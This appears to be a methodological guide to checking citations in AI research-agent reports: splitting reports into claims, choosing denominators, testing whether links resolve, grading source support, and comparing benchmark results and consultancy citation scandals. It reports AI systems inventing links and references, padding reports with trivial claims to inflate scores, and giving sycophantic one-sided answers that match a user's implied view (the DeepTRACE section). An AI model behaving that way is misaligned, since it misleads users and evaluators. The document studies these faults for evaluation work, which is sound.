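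The tester should save each cited page as soon as the report is ready, because the page may change. If the V3 cost $249 when the agent looked and costs $229 when a checker looks, a correct claim will seem wrong. Repeating the search later is no substitute for saving the pages, because the results may change too. *DR Tulu* (2025) reports that the same search gave noticeably different results within a short interval and diverged further after a week. A saved text copy makes the page searchable, and a screenshot records which size or model the shop was displaying. Even an immediate copy may differ from what the agent read, because the agent may have used a cached page or seen prices for another country. The page text that the agent received is better evidence, if the trajectory includes it.

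Saving the pages that the agent found but didn't cite also helps, because they can show where it credited a claim to the wrong page or left out relevant information. In the shopping study, the ChatGPT API's searches returned an average of 37.4 pages per answer, of which 3.2 were cited.

### Splitting the report into claims

The usual way to check a long text dates from 2023, when Min and colleagues introduced FActScore. It splits a text into "atomic facts" (short sentences with one piece of information each), checks each against a trusted source and calculates the share the source supports. Later methods mostly try to stop the splitting from changing the text's meaning.

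Take the sentence "The 2024 trial showed that drug X halves migraine days in adults". It contains at least five claims:

1. There was a trial of drug X in 2024.
2. The participants were adults.
3. Participants who took drug X had half as many migraine days.
4. The trial showed that the drug caused the reduction.
5. The trial showed that the effect holds for adults in general, and not only for the participants.

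The third claim is incomplete because the sentence doesn't give the comparison. Suppose migraine days fell from 14 to 7 a month with the drug and from 14 to 11 with a placebo. Migraine days with the drug would then be half what they were at the start of the trial, but only about 36% lower than with the placebo. The splitter should note the missing comparison but not supply one, because that would add a claim the report didn't make.

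A careless splitter might produce only "There was a trial in 2024" and "Drug X halves migraine days in adults", losing the word "showed". Suppose another report has the more cautious sentence "The 2024 trial suggested that drug X may halve migraine days in adults". If the splitter also drops "suggested" and "may", it produces the same two claims from both reports. They then get the same mark, although one may overstate the trial's result and the other be accurate.

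Leaving the trial out of a claim causes another error. A checker who sees only "Drug X halves migraine days in adults" might find a larger trial from 2025 that supports it and mark the claim as correct, even if the 2024 trial was inconclusive. *Towards Effective Extraction and Evaluation of Factual Claims* (Metropolitansky and Larson, 2025) gives a similar example. A sentence says that John Smith supported government regulations during a podcast on electric vehicles. If it is shortened to "John Smith supports government regulations", a checker who finds that he opposes regulation of AI may think the claim is false.

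Metropolitansky and Larson propose three tests for a list of claims. Every claim should follow from the original text, the list should cover everything in the text that someone could verify, and each claim should keep any context that would change the verdict. They don't require claims to be as small as possible, because there is no obvious place to stop splitting. For example, "California and New York implemented a plastic bag ban" can be split into one claim for each state, but further splitting could produce "California exists".

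When four methods of extracting claims were compared on answers from Microsoft Copilot, they produced between 7,420 and 27,717 claims. The method that produced the most claims also had the highest share that didn't follow from the text, about 11%. The method that produced the fewest was very accurate but missed much of the verifiable information. *DecMetrics* (2025) points out that splitting the same text into a different number of claims changes its score, so error rates from different methods aren't directly comparable.

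A newer method, *TriQua* (Liu, Thoma and Rettinger, 2026), keeps the details attached to the main claim. It represents a statement as a subject, a relation and an object, plus any number of qualifiers for things like time, place and origin. The migraine sentence would have "drug X, halves, migraine days" as its main claim, with "adults" and "2024 trial" as qualifiers. A tester checking for overstatement should add a qualifier for "showed", because TriQua has no separate category for strength of wording.

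The center counts as one unit, and so does each qualifier, so a claim with m qualifiers has m + 1 units and can be partly right. With three qualifiers, the migraine claim would score 75% if only "showed" were wrong. Scoring by unit shows where the error is but may make it look minor, so the tester should also record whether the whole claim is supported.

TriQua's scores on 157 biographies written by ChatGPT were slightly closer to human scores than those of two older methods. But when Liu and colleagues tested short claims with the evidence already supplied, checking each claim whole worked better than any method of splitting. Errors made during splitting carry over into the verdict, and wrongly rejecting one part can cause a correct claim to be rejected. A short claim that a checker can easily judge is therefore better left whole. For longer sentences, keeping the original next to its list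 of claims lets a second person see what the splitter dropped.

### Choosing what to divide by

After judging the claims, the tester must choose a denominator. For example, a test might cover 20 reports with 100 claims each. Of the 2,000 claims, 1,600 have citations, and the cited sources fail to support 240 of those. The other 400 have no source, so they also count as unsupported. Experts decided before the test which claims would count as important, and each report contains ten of them.

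| Denominator | Unsupported | Reported rate |
|---|---|---|
| Cited claims | 240 of 1,600 | 15% |
| All claims | 640 of 2,000 | 32% |
| Important claims | 80 of 200 | 40% |
| Whole reports, counted if any important claim is unsupported | 17 of 20 | 85% |

All four rates describe the same reports. The 15% is useful for judging the citations, but an agent could improve it by removing the links from its weakest claims. The 85% is closer to what a reader needs to know before relying on a report.

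The choice can reverse a ranking. Fan and colleagues, who left out claims without citations, found that the source fully supported the claim in 69% of Qwen's claim-source pairs and 56% of Perplexity's. But Qwen's reports averaged 117 pairs and Perplexity's 25, so a Qwen report had roughly 36 pairs without full support and a Perplexity report about 11. A reader who wants few errors per report might prefer Perplexity, although its reports contain much less information.

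Counting uncited claims without considering the total can unfairly penalize long reports. LiveResearchBench scores missing citations this way, giving 50 for 9 or 10 uncited claims and 10 for 18 or more. A report with 18 uncited claims out of 200 would therefore score much worse than one with 10 out of 20. This may partly explain the low score of OpenAI's o3 Deep Research, which wrote long reports, though Wang and colleagues also found that it often left key statements uncited.

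Padding affects any rate based on all claims. If 10 of a report's 20 claims are unsupported, the rate is 50%. Adding 80 claims like "Sleep is important for health", each with a suitable source, lowers the rate to 10%, although all 10 unsupported claims remain. *Core* (2024) identifies two ways to inflate such a score: adding vague, trivially true statements, and repeating or paraphrasing safe ones. It recommends counting only claims that are informative and unique. Liu and colleagues also found that counting each repeated unit only once brought TriQua's scores slightly closer to human ones.

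Another remedy is to give important claims more weight, as *All Claims Are Equal, but Some Claims Are More Equal Than Others* (2025) proposes. To decide which facts are important, *MAD-Fact* (2025) has several strong models answer the question and gives more weight to facts that more of them mention. This is easy to automate, but it could give little weight to a rare side effect that only one model mentioned. A person who knows the subject can instead judge importance by asking whether a reader would decide differently if the claim were wrong.

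None of these rates reflects omissions. One older method, SAFE, addresses this by setting a target of K supported facts. A report with S supported facts then gets a coverage score of

min(S/K, 1)

so 5 supported facts against a target of 50 score 10%. But trivial facts count towards K as well, and the choice of K is subjective. *Beyond Precision* (2026) instead compares the report with a list of facts taken from sources and weights them by importance. A tester can do the same on a small scale by listing the essential points before reading any reports. For the question about magnesium and sleep, the list would include the larger trial that found no effect.

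## Checking that the cited sources exist

A checker can find out whether a source exists without understanding the claim it is cited for, so this is the easiest check of a report's citations, and software can do much of it. It still takes care, because a page that has disappeared and a page that never existed give the same error message.

### The procedure

The checker opens the link and compares the page's title, author and date with the reference. If the page doesn't load, the checker tries again in an ordinary browser, since many sites block automated visitors. If it still doesn't load, the checker looks for an archived copy. The Wayback Machine, a public web archive, keeps dated copies of pages, and a copy shows that the address once led to a page. A copy the tester saved as soon as the report was ready is even better.

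The checker then searches for the title and authors in bibliographic databases. PubMed covers medicine and biology, while Crossref, OpenAlex and Google Scholar cover scholarly work more generally. If the exact title isn't there, searching for an author's name with a few words from the title may find the source, because the language model may have misworded the title. For news articles and shop pages, the checker can use the site's own search box. A source counts as found only when the checker locates the source itself. A citation to it in another document isn't enough, because people and AI systems copy invented references.

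| Result | What the checker found | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Live | The link opens the source that the reference describes | The shop's page for the Norvane V3 |
| Dead but once real | The link fails, but an archive has a copy | A magazine's noise test that has since gone offline |
| Garbled | A real source clearly matches, but the title, author or year is wrong | The magnesium trial with a reworded title and the wrong year |
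| Fabricated | The link, the archive and the databases all turn up nothing | The 2021 paper by "Harlow and Petersen" |

Some references can't be confirmed as real or fabricated. "Norvane, *Product Information*, 2025" is too vague to match to a source, and a link may lead to a site that blocks the checker. These references belong in a separate "undetermined" group, because counting them as fabricated would inflate the fabrication rate.

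### False alarms and misses

*Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch, 2026) gives figures for the most common false alarm, a link that returns code 403 because the server refuses the visitor. In one test, between 6.6% and 17.0% of links returned this code, depending on the model, and most of them led to academic publishers. The researchers used a real browser to open a sample of 600 links that their software couldn't classify. Of these, 32% showed a normal page, 57% led to a working site that blocked the visit or asked for payment, and 11% were dead. Only 0.3% of the links with code 403 were dead.

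A single website can distort the measured failure rate. Reddit limits automated visits, and 18.2% of the links from OpenAI's GPT-5.1 led there. The researchers opened some of the Reddit links by hand, found that they worked, and counted them all as live, which gave the model a failure rate of 8.5%. Counting them all as dead would have raised it to 26.7%.

Gaps in the archive also cause false alarms. If a shop removes a page before the Wayback Machine copies it, the page looks the same as an invented one.

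The bad references that a link checker misses are harder to notice. A model can link an invented title to a real address, such as "Harlow and Petersen" to the home page of a real sleep journal. Software that only tests whether links open will mark this reference as live. It may do the same with a page that loads normally but contains only the words "This product is no longer available". Comparing the title in the reference with the title on the page catches both problems.

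### Invented links in AI answers

Rao and colleagues ran their main comparison on the 100 questions of DeepResearch Bench, for which other researchers had already collected reports from 23 systems. They analyzed ten of those systems: two research agents and eight models that search the web before giving a shorter answer. They used software to request every link, and counted a link as "non-resolving" if the connection failed or the server returned an error other than 403. The software then looked up each non-resolving link in the Wayback Machine. They classified the link as "stale" if the archive had a copy from any date, and as "hallucinated" if it had none.

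| System | Links | Non-resolving | Hallucinated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro Deep Research (agent) | 11,309 | 18.5% | 13.3% |
| OpenAI Deep Research (agent) | 4,121 | 10.1% | 3.5% |
| GPT-4o with search | 387 | 8.8% | 8.8% |
| GPT-4o mini with search | 402 | 8.7% | 8.7% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 296 | 7.4% | 7.4% |
| GPT-4.1 | 336 | 5.4% | 5.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro with search | 1,609 | 5.9% | 4.8% |
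| Gemini 2.5 Flash with search | 2,433 | 5.4% | 4.6% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet with search | 1,735 | 8.5% | 3.2% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet with search | 641 | 7.8% | 3.0% |

The paper summarizes these results as 3–13% of links hallucinated and 5–18% non-resolving. The ranges exclude 13 systems with unusable data, including three for which the test classified every link as hallucinated. The paper also reports a total of 53,090 links, but the ten systems in the table account for only 23,269.

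The two agents had a combined hallucination rate of 10.7%, against 4.8% for the other eight systems. Rao and colleagues conclude that agents invent links more often, and they suggest that an agent may blend the addresses of several pages it has read into one that doesn't exist. But Gemini's agent supplied 73% of the agents' links, so the combined rate mostly reflects Gemini's results. OpenAI's agent, at 3.5%, had a lower rate than most of the search models. A fairer conclusion is that one of the two agents had a serious problem in 2025. The difference is even larger per report, because Gemini's agent gave about 113 links per question and OpenAI's about 41. A typical Gemini report therefore had roughly 15 hallucinated links, and an OpenAI report had one or two.

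Stale and hallucinated links may have different causes. About 65% of the OpenAI agent's non-resolving links had once been real, as one would expect if it searches an index with some out-of-date entries. None of the non-resolving links from the four smaller OpenAI systems had an archived copy. The researchers think these models may have written addresses from memory, but they couldn't see inside the systems to confirm it, and each of the four had only about 20 to 35 such links.

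The paper calls its hallucination rates conservative lower bounds, but they are better read as estimates that could be off in either direction. It acknowledges that a real page missing from the archive counts as hallucinated, which pushes the rate up. Failed connections count as non-resolving, yet when the researchers tried a sample of these links in a real browser, slightly over half led to working sites. The researchers excluded links that returned a 403 error, but almost all of those were live, so the exclusion can hide very few invented ones.

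To compare fields, the team put 2,177 expert-written questions from the ExpertQA collection to three newer search models and checked 168,021 links. The share of links that did not resolve was 4.2% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 8.5% for GPT-5.1 and 9.4% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. By field, it ranged from 5.4% in business to 11.4% in theology. Medicine was close to the top at 10.8%, mainly because of Claude, whose rate was 17.4% there and 4.0% in mathematics. These are rates of broken links, not invented ones, and the researchers seem to have taken the addresses from the lists of sources returned by each company's search tool rather than from the answers themselves. The differences between fields may therefore reflect how often websites move or delete pages more than how often models invent links.

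### Letting the model check its own links

Rao and colleagues also released urlhealth, a small program that an AI system can call while writing to check whether a link is live, dead but archived, probably hallucinated or unknown. The same three models answered 435 of the ExpertQA questions with access to the tool, and they could replace any link that failed.

| Model | Non-resolving before | Non-resolving after |
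|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 16.0% | 0.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 6.1% | 0.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 4.9% | 0.8% |

These are large reductions, between 6-fold and 79-fold, for a step that takes very little work. They exclude the 10% to 20% of links that the program marked as unknown. The "before" figures also differ a lot from those in the main study (Claude's was 9.4% there and 4.9% here), so the rate depends on how the links are checked. A weaker model, GPT-5 nano, called the tool but kept proposing links that the tool had flagged, and 7.5% of its final links were still bad. The researchers didn't try the tool on research agents or test whether the replacement links supported the claims. A model that needs a working link could pick one that only looks relevant.

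### The audit of biomedical papers

The same kind of check works on documents that people publish under their own names. In May 2026, Maxim Topaz of Columbia University and colleagues published an audit in *The Lancet* that covered about 2.5 million biomedical papers. Topaz looked into the problem because an AI app he was using to polish a paper had inserted a fake citation, which got past several reviewers before an editor caught it, he told CBS News in *AI is fabricating citations in biomedical studies, researchers find*.

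The papers came from the open-access part of PubMed Central, a free archive, and dated from January 2023 to February 2026. CIDRAP's *Review uncovers rising rate of fake references in published biomedical papers* (2026) describes the method. Many references carry a PubMed identifier, a number that belongs to one paper. The team's software looked up the number and compared the title on record with the title in the reference, so it could catch a real identifier attached to an invented title. After filtering out likely false alarms, it searched for the remaining titles in PubMed, Crossref, OpenAlex and Google Scholar. A reference counted as fabricated if its title was in none of the four, and as an ordinary error if the title turned up under another identifier.

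Of 97.1 million references, the software flagged 4,046 as fabricated, or about one in 24,000. They appeared in 2,810 papers, and most of those papers had only one or two. The trend is more worrying than the total:

- In 2023 there were about 4 fabricated references per 10,000 papers. By the end of 2025 there were 51.3, a rise of more than twelvefold, and in the first seven weeks of 2026 there were 56.9.
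- One paper in 2,828 had at least one fabricated reference in 2023, one in 458 in 2025 and one in 277 in early 2026. By this measure the rise is about tenfold.

The team estimated the software's precision, the share of flagged references that were fabricated, at about 91%, so some 360 of the 4,046 flagged references would be false alarms. Practical Neurology notes that the team didn't estimate recall, the share of all fabricated references that the software caught. According to HealthDay, the software also skipped the 23% of references without a PubMed identifier. An invented paper has no identifier of its own, so the skipped references may well contain more fabrications than the ones the software checked.

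The audit doesn't establish that AI was the cause. The rise began in mid-2024, about when papers written with the help of chatbots would have started to appear, and the researchers suspect a link. But they also found signs of paper mills (businesses that sell fraudulent manuscripts) and say changes in which journals the archive includes may have contributed. Publishers had taken no action on 98.4% of the affected papers at the time of the audit, according to The Decoder's *AI-hallucinated citations are creeping into papers that shape clinical guidelines, researchers warn*.

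### Deloitte, EY and KPMG

Four reports from large consulting firms show how people find invented references and how much harder it is to prove where those references came from.

Deloitte Australia wrote a report for the Australian government on an IT system that automates penalties for jobseekers. Storyboard18's *Deloitte to repay Australian govt over flawed $440,000 report aided by AI* (2025) credits Christopher Rudge, a researcher, with identifying the errors, including citations of academic papers that don't exist. Deloitte confirmed that some references were wrong and agreed to repay the final installment of its AU$440,000 fee, according to City AM's *Deloitte refunds Australian government after AI ‘made up citations’ in report*. A corrected version disclosed that the firm had used a generative AI system, Azure OpenAI, but Deloitte didn't say that AI had caused the errors.

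Deloitte Canada wrote a 526-page health staffing plan for Newfoundland and Labrador for nearly $1.6 million. The Independent, a local news outlet, reported in *Major N.L. healthcare report contains errors likely generated by A.I* that it had found at least four false citations in the plan, partly by asking the supposed authors. Martha MacLeod, a retired nursing professor, replied that her team had never done the cost-effectiveness analysis the plan credited to it and had never had the financial data to do one. Another citation linked to an unrelated article in a real journal, so checking only that the link opens would not have caught it. The journal's owner later confirmed that it had never published the cited paper.

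Deloitte Canada stood by its recommendations and promised to correct the citations. It said AI "was not used to write the report" but was "selectively used to support a small number of research citations", according to The Independent's *Deloitte breaks silence on N.L. healthcare report*. Topaz describes the same habit among scientists, who write a statement and then ask an AI tool for a source.

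The other two cases come from GPTZero, which sells software for detecting AI-written text and false citations, and so gains customers from findings like these. The company told Fortune (2026) that its citation checker is more than 99% accurate. On its website, it claims more narrowly that the tool catches 99 of 100 flawed citations, and concedes that false alarms are more common because the tool flags anything it can't verify online.

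GPTZero's investigation series *Chasing the Hallucinations* began with a 2025 EY Canada report on fraud in loyalty programs. GPTZero found that almost all the web addresses in the report's sources were broken or fake and that more than half of the titles matched no real source. One entry was a 2022 McKinsey report that doesn't exist, but the same reference had appeared six months earlier in a blog post on a financial technology site. Searching for the title would have turned up that post, which a hurried checker might take as confirmation that the McKinsey report exists.

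Some of GPTZero's other verdicts on EY are weaker than they look. For four of the eight sources it sets out in detail, the only reason it gives is a link that returns a "not found" error. It adds that one of these articles "has been removed or never existed". It doesn't mention looking for archived copies, which could have shown whether the article had ever existed. According to International Accounting Bulletin, EY removed the report and said that it was examining how it had approved it and that the work wasn't for a client. EY didn't admit in that response to using AI, which GPTZero inferred from the errors and the style of the text.

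The second investigation in GPTZero's *Chasing the Hallucinations* found that only 5 of the 45 citations in KPMG's report on how companies use AI agents pointed accurately to a real source. Another 28 had a wrong title, author or date but probably referred to something real, and 12 were too vague to match. For example, the report cites "Laura: In-Car Experience with ChatGPT" by the carmaker Škoda, but the article's title is "Škoda's voice assistant Laura now enhanced with ChatGPT capabilities". GPTZero classifies 16 of the 28 as hallucinations because its definition includes real references that an AI system has probably altered. This section classifies them as garbled, and none of the 45 is clearly a fabricated source.

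The *Financial Times* verified GPTZero's findings on KPMG. The Decoder's *KPMG fabricated AI case studies* reports that UBS, the NHS, Swiss Federal Railways and Transport for London disputed what KPMG's report said about them. KPMG took the report down and began its own investigation. A spokesperson told reporters that the firm expects its staff to check AI output and verify sources, according to The Next Web's *KPMG pulled its AI report*. That statement does not confirm that anyone used AI for this report. GPTZero infers AI use from the pattern of errors, such as topics in place of authors' names, and the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1563* (2026) lists the system and the extent of AI involvement as unconfirmed.

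### What an existence check can't show

A claim with an invented source may still be true. Deloitte Canada cited a nonexistent paper for the statement that the pandemic had increased respiratory therapists' workload and stress, which few people would dispute. Even when a source is real, it may not support the claim. GPTZero matched 33 of KPMG's citations to real sources and judged that 14 of those didn't support the claim at all. One was a 2019 press release about a Japanese railway company joining a transport alliance. KPMG cited it as evidence that the railway uses AI agents to recommend trips and predict disruptions, but it doesn't mention AI.

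## Checking that each source supports its claim

A link checker would pass KPMG's railway press release because the page loads. Agents do much worse when someone checks whether the cited page supports the claim. *Cited but Not Verified* (Onweller, Lumer and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 language models as research agents. For twelve of them, more than 94% of the cited pages loaded, but even the best model's cited pages supported only 77% of the statements linked to them.

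### Grading one claim

The checker takes a claim from the list, opens the saved copy of the page it cites and looks for the relevant passage. Searching the page for a number or name from the claim usually finds it, but the search can fail if the page uses different units or shows the price in an image. The checker copies the passage next to the claim before choosing a grade. This lets a second person review the grade without reading the whole page, and makes the checker less likely to accept a page that covers the right subject but doesn't support the claim.

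| Grade | Claim in the report | What the cited page has |
|---|---|---|
| Full support | The V3 weighs 2.6 kg | A listed weight of 2.6 kg |
| Partial support | The V3 cleans for 60 minutes on a charge | Up to 60 minutes, on the lowest setting |
| No support | The V3 has a washable filter | Nothing about filters |

A partial grade covers both half-supported sentences and overstatements, so the checker should note which one applies. A page that contradicts the claim also counts as no support, but the checker should note the contradiction separately, because the report has presented evidence against the claim as evidence for it.

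Some claims need more than one source to support them. "The V3 is lighter than the V2" might link to two shop pages that each list one product's weight. Fan and colleagues grade a claim separately against each source it cites, so neither page would count as full support, although together they prove the claim. Grading the pages together fixes this, but a useless link can then go unnoticed among good ones. A tester can do both, using the joint grade to assess the claim and the separate grades to assess the links.

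If the cited page doesn't support the claim, the checker searches the other pages that the agent retrieved. Suppose the report cites the shop for the V3's noise level, but a search for "68" finds the figure in the magazine's test. This is a misattribution, and changing the link corrects it. If none of the pages has the figure, it either came from the model's training data or was made up, and the checker can't tell which from the pages. The figure may still be right, but the report needs a new source for it or has to drop it. The search depends on how complete the record of retrieved pages is. Without the trajectory, the checker can search only the pages that the report cites, and finding nothing there is much weaker evidence that the agent never retrieved the figure.

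Most published studies use a judge model for grading, and judge models make mistakes too. *DeepFact* (2026) describes a checker built for this kind of work that correctly judged 83.4% of the claims in the paper's own benchmark.

### Claims without a citation

A sentence with no link may still have a source. If a report cites a magnesium trial and continues "Participants took it for eight weeks", a reader will assume the trial supports the second sentence too. A checker that looks only at linked sentences would skip that second sentence.

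Han, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *DEER*, try to include such sentences. DEER is a benchmark of 50 report-writing tasks, mostly developed at LG AI Research. A language model sorts the claims in each report into six types. Type A claims have their own citation. Types B and C have none, but their support appears elsewhere in the report. Types D to F are structural, can't be verified or have no identifiable support. For a sentence s of type A, B or C, the model collects the sources to check as

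V(s) = C(s) ∪ ⋃ C(k), for every k in R(s)

where C(s) is the set of citations attached to s, and R(s) is the set of earlier sentences whose meaning s depends on. "Participants took it for eight weeks" has no citations of its own, so C(s) is empty, but it depends on the sentence before it and inherits the link to the trial.

Onweller and colleagues instead apply a citation at the end of a passage to the uncited sentences before it, because language models often place one link after several related claims. If a report reads "Magnesium is cheap. In one trial it shortened the time people took to fall asleep" and then links to the trial, this method would count the trial as failing to support the claim about price, even though that claim may simply have had no citation. The tester should decide which sentences a citation covers before grading, and keep citations applied to earlier sentences in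 a separate column so that readers can see how much this rule changes the result.

DEER doesn't check an invented figure against evidence if the report gives no source for it anywhere, although readers most need to know about such claims. Anyone calculating the supported share of all factual claims should count them as unsupported. DEER's sorting of claims into types is also unreliable. Han and colleagues measured it with F1, a score that combines the share of the model's labels that are right with the share of true cases it finds. GPT-5-mini scored about 69 out of 100 for sorting and up to 92 for deciding whether a source supports a claim.

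DEER's measure of information integrity draws on claim checks of this kind. Models without web search scored between 1.1 and 2.3 out of 10, models with search between 5.2 and 7.0, and research agents between 6.0 and 7.1. Searching therefore makes a large difference, while a dedicated research mode adds little on average. OpenAI's agent scored highest, at 7.14, but Claude Opus 4.5 did better with ordinary web search (7.03) than in its research mode (6.04).

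### A worked example

In a hypothetical example, a report has 40 claims. Thirty have one citation each, and ten have none. The checker finds that the cited pages fully support 21 of the 30 cited claims, partly support 5 and don't support 4.

| Measure | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Citation accuracy, counting only full support | 21/30 | 70% |
| Citation accuracy, counting partial support too | 26/30 | 87% |
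| Average score, with +1 for full, 0 for partial and −1 for no support | (21 − 4)/30 | 0.57 |
| Supported share of all claims | 21/40 | 52.5% |

A company could accurately advertise the 87%, and a critic could just as accurately quote the 52.5%. The result also depends on how uncited claims are counted. If a source cited earlier fully supports six of the ten uncited claims, the supported share of all claims rises to 27/40, or 67.5%.

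The average score is the hardest of these figures to interpret, because different reports can share it. A report with 17 fully supported claims, 13 partly supported ones and no unsupported ones also averages 17/30, or 0.57. Its citation accuracy is only 57%, but every cited page supports its claim at least in part. Publishing all three counts lets readers tell such reports apart.

Searching for misattributions can also change the citation accuracy. If the checker finds support for two of the four unsupported claims on other pages the agent retrieved, correcting those two links raises the accuracy to 23/30, or 77%, without changing the text.

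### Why two benchmarks rank the same companies differently

*DeepResearch Bench* (Du, Xu and colleagues, 2025) grades each citation as supported or unsupported. A judge model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, extracts each statement and the web address it cites, and merges statements that repeat the same fact from the same page. Software then fetches the page, and the judge decides whether it contains enough evidence for the statement. The benchmark reports citation accuracy and "effective citations", the average number of supported statement-and-source pairs per report. The second figure keeps an agent from looking good just because it cites very little.

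Fan and colleagues use the +1, 0, −1 scale and publish the average score and the share of pairs with full support. If p is the share with full support and n the share with none, the average score is p − n, so n is p minus the average. For OpenAI, n is 0.71 − 0.49 = 0.22. The last two columns of the table give the other two shares, calculated this way, so rounding may have moved them by about a percentage point.

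| Agent | Citation accuracy (Du) | Effective citations per report (Du) | Full support (Fan) | Partial support (Fan) | No support (Fan) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 90.2% | 31.3 | 56% | 30% | 14% |
| Grok | 83.6% | 8.2 | not tested | not tested | not tested |
| Gemini | 81.4% | 111.2 | 55% | 36% | 9% |
| OpenAI | 78.0% | 40.8 | 71% | 7% | 22% |
| Qwen | not tested | not tested | 69% | 17% | 14% |

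OpenAI has the lowest citation accuracy in the first study and the highest share of full support in the second. The way the studies grade partial support probably explains much of the reversal. OpenAI's citations tended to support a claim fully or not at all, while Gemini's often gave partial support. If partial support counts as support, Fan and colleagues' figures become 91% for Gemini, 86% for Perplexity and Qwen, and 78% for OpenAI, which is then last in both studies. The studies also used different questions and judges, so the grading scale may not be the only reason.

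Neither set of figures shows which agent cites best. Du and colleagues recruited more than 70 people to grade the quality of reports, but not their citations. Gemini 2.5 Flash also graded an agent made by the same company. The benchmark probably leaves out pages that won't load. In the link study described above, 18.5% of the links in Gemini's reports on these questions failed. If failed links counted as unsupported, an accuracy of 81.4% would leave almost no room for other errors.

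On FINDER's expanded versions of the same questions, OpenAI's o3 Deep Research had the highest citation accuracy by Du and colleagues' measure, at only 65.98%, The Decoder reported.

### DeepTRACE: comparing every statement with every source

A checker who looks only at the links in a report won't notice that a better source was available. Narayanan Venkit, Laban and colleagues, in *DeepTRACE*, a paper presented at the ICLR machine-learning conference in 2026, compare each statement with all the sources that the system lists. The method has six steps:

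1. Software puts a question to the system's public website and saves the answer, its citations and its list of sources.
2. GPT-5 splits the answer into statements and marks each as relevant to the question or not. For debate questions, it also marks whether a statement is for, against or neutral towards the view implied in the question.
3. For debate questions, GPT-5 rates the confidence of the answer's tone from 1 to 5.
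4. Software downloads the text of the listed sources. About 15% of them couldn't be read, and the researchers left those out.
5. Software builds the citation matrix, a grid with a row for each statement and a column for each source, and marks which statement cites which source.
6. GPT-5 fills in a second grid of the same shape, the support matrix, by judging which source supports which statement.

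An invented answer about the V3 shows how the two grids work together. It has four statements and lists three sources.

| Statement | Shop's page | Magazine test | Cleaning blog |
|---|---|---|---|
| It weighs 2.6 kg | cited, supports | supports | |
| Its noise level is 68 decibels | cited | supports | |
| It costs $249 | supports | | |
| It has a washable filter | | | cited |

If C is the citation matrix and S the support matrix, with 1 for a mark and 0 for a blank, then

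citation accuracy = Σ(C × S) / ΣC

citation thoroughness = Σ(C × S) / ΣS

where C × S multiplies the two grids cell by cell and Σ adds up the cells. Only one cell has both marks. There are three citations and four cases of support, so accuracy is 1/3 and thoroughness is 1/4. Low thoroughness isn't always a fault, since nobody needs five links for the price of a vacuum cleaner. But the noise row shows exactly what went wrong: the system had the right source and cited another.

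Three more measures come from the same grids. The share of unsupported statements is 1/4, because no source backs the washable filter. The share of uncited sources is 1/3, because the answer never cites the magazine. "Source necessity" is the share of sources needed to support every statement that has support. Here it is 2/3, because the blog adds nothing. The paper calculates this with an algorithm for a related problem, minimum vertex cover, which can count a source as necessary even when another source supports all the same statements. The remaining three measures are the share of relevant statements, whether an answer to a debate question is one-sided, and whether it is overconfident. An answer is one-sided unless it contains statements both for and against, and overconfident if it is one-sided and has a confidence rating of 5.

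The researchers asked 303 questions in August 2025. Of these, 168 were debate questions from ProCon, a website that sets out both sides of controversies, and 135 came from experts in fields such as medicine and meteorology. The table lists the research modes first, then ordinary AI search.

| System | Citation accuracy | One-sided answers | Overconfident answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, research | 79.1% | 54.7% | 15.2% |
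| You.com, research | 72.3% | 63.1% | 19.6% |
| Copilot Think Deeper | 62.1% | 94.8% | 0.0% |
| Perplexity, research | 58.0% | 63.1% | 5.6% |
| Gemini, research | 50.3% | 80.1% | 11.2% |
| You.com, ARI research | 39.3% | 0.0% | not given |
| You.com, search | 68.3% | 51.6% | 19.4% |
| Bing, search | 65.8% | 48.7% | 29.5% |
| Perplexity, search | 49.0% | 83.4% | 81.6% |
| GPT-4.5, search | 39.8% | 90.4% | 70.7% |
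| GPT-5, search | 31.4% | 69.7% | 16.4% |

The paper summarizes citation accuracy as 40–80%, which fits the research modes if the lowest figure, 39.3%, is rounded up. It reports Gemini's accuracy as 50.3% in the results table but 40.3% in the discussion. Perplexity had the most accurate citations of the four agents in Du and colleagues' study but ranks fourth of the six research modes here, which also suggests that these rankings depend on the method.

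The paper's shares of unsupported statements, which run from 12.5% for GPT-5's research mode to 97.5% for Perplexity's, deserve little weight. For three systems (GPT-5's research and search modes and You.com's ARI), the share of relevant statements and the share of unsupported statements add up to exactly 100%, which looks like a calculation error because the two measure different things. Perplexity's 97.5% is also hard to reconcile with its 58% citation accuracy, because a citation is accurate only if its source supports the statement. Both figures could be right only if nearly all the accurate citations were attached to statements that GPT-5 had marked as irrelevant. Across 100 checks, GPT-5's judgments of support had a correlation of 0.62 with human judgments, which the paper calls moderate.

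On debate questions, Perplexity's ordinary search gave overconfident answers 81.6% of the time, compared with 5.6% in research mode. Every research mode with a reported figure stayed below 20%. These modes sounded more careful, but all except ARI still presented only one side more than half the time.

Part of the one-sidedness comes from the questions. One is why alternative energy can't effectively replace fossil fuels, and a report that lists the reasons does what the user asked. But Narayanan Venkit and colleagues object that GPT-5's research mode gave one-sided answers to both the "pro" and the "con" version of the same debate. They call this sycophancy, meaning the system agrees with whatever view the user seems to hold. Two people with opposite opinions could each receive a report that confirms their own. Checking citations wouldn't expose the problem, because every claim in both reports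 might be fully supported.

### Working links, relevant pages and unsupported facts

Onweller and colleagues at the consulting firm PwC mark each citation pass or fail on three tests. They check whether the page loads, whether it covers the same topic as the claim, and whether it supports the claim's facts, numbers and dates. Software extracts the citations and tests the links, and a judge model marks the other two tests. A citation fails the third test if the page contradicts the claim or doesn't mention it, or if the judge model's verdict is uncertain. To calibrate the judge model, the researchers reviewed 50 to 100 of its verdicts by hand.

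| Model | Page loads | Page is relevant | Page supports the facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 98.7% | 95.7% | 76.8% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 98.9% | 91.1% | 68.9% |
| GPT-5.2 | 98.3% | 92.3% | 58.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 97.2% | 83.9% | 54.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94.1% | 80.7% | 48.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 100.0% | 93.7% | 47.7% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 99.3% | 87.4% | 38.9% |
| OSS-120B | 83.9% | 68.7% | 24.4% |

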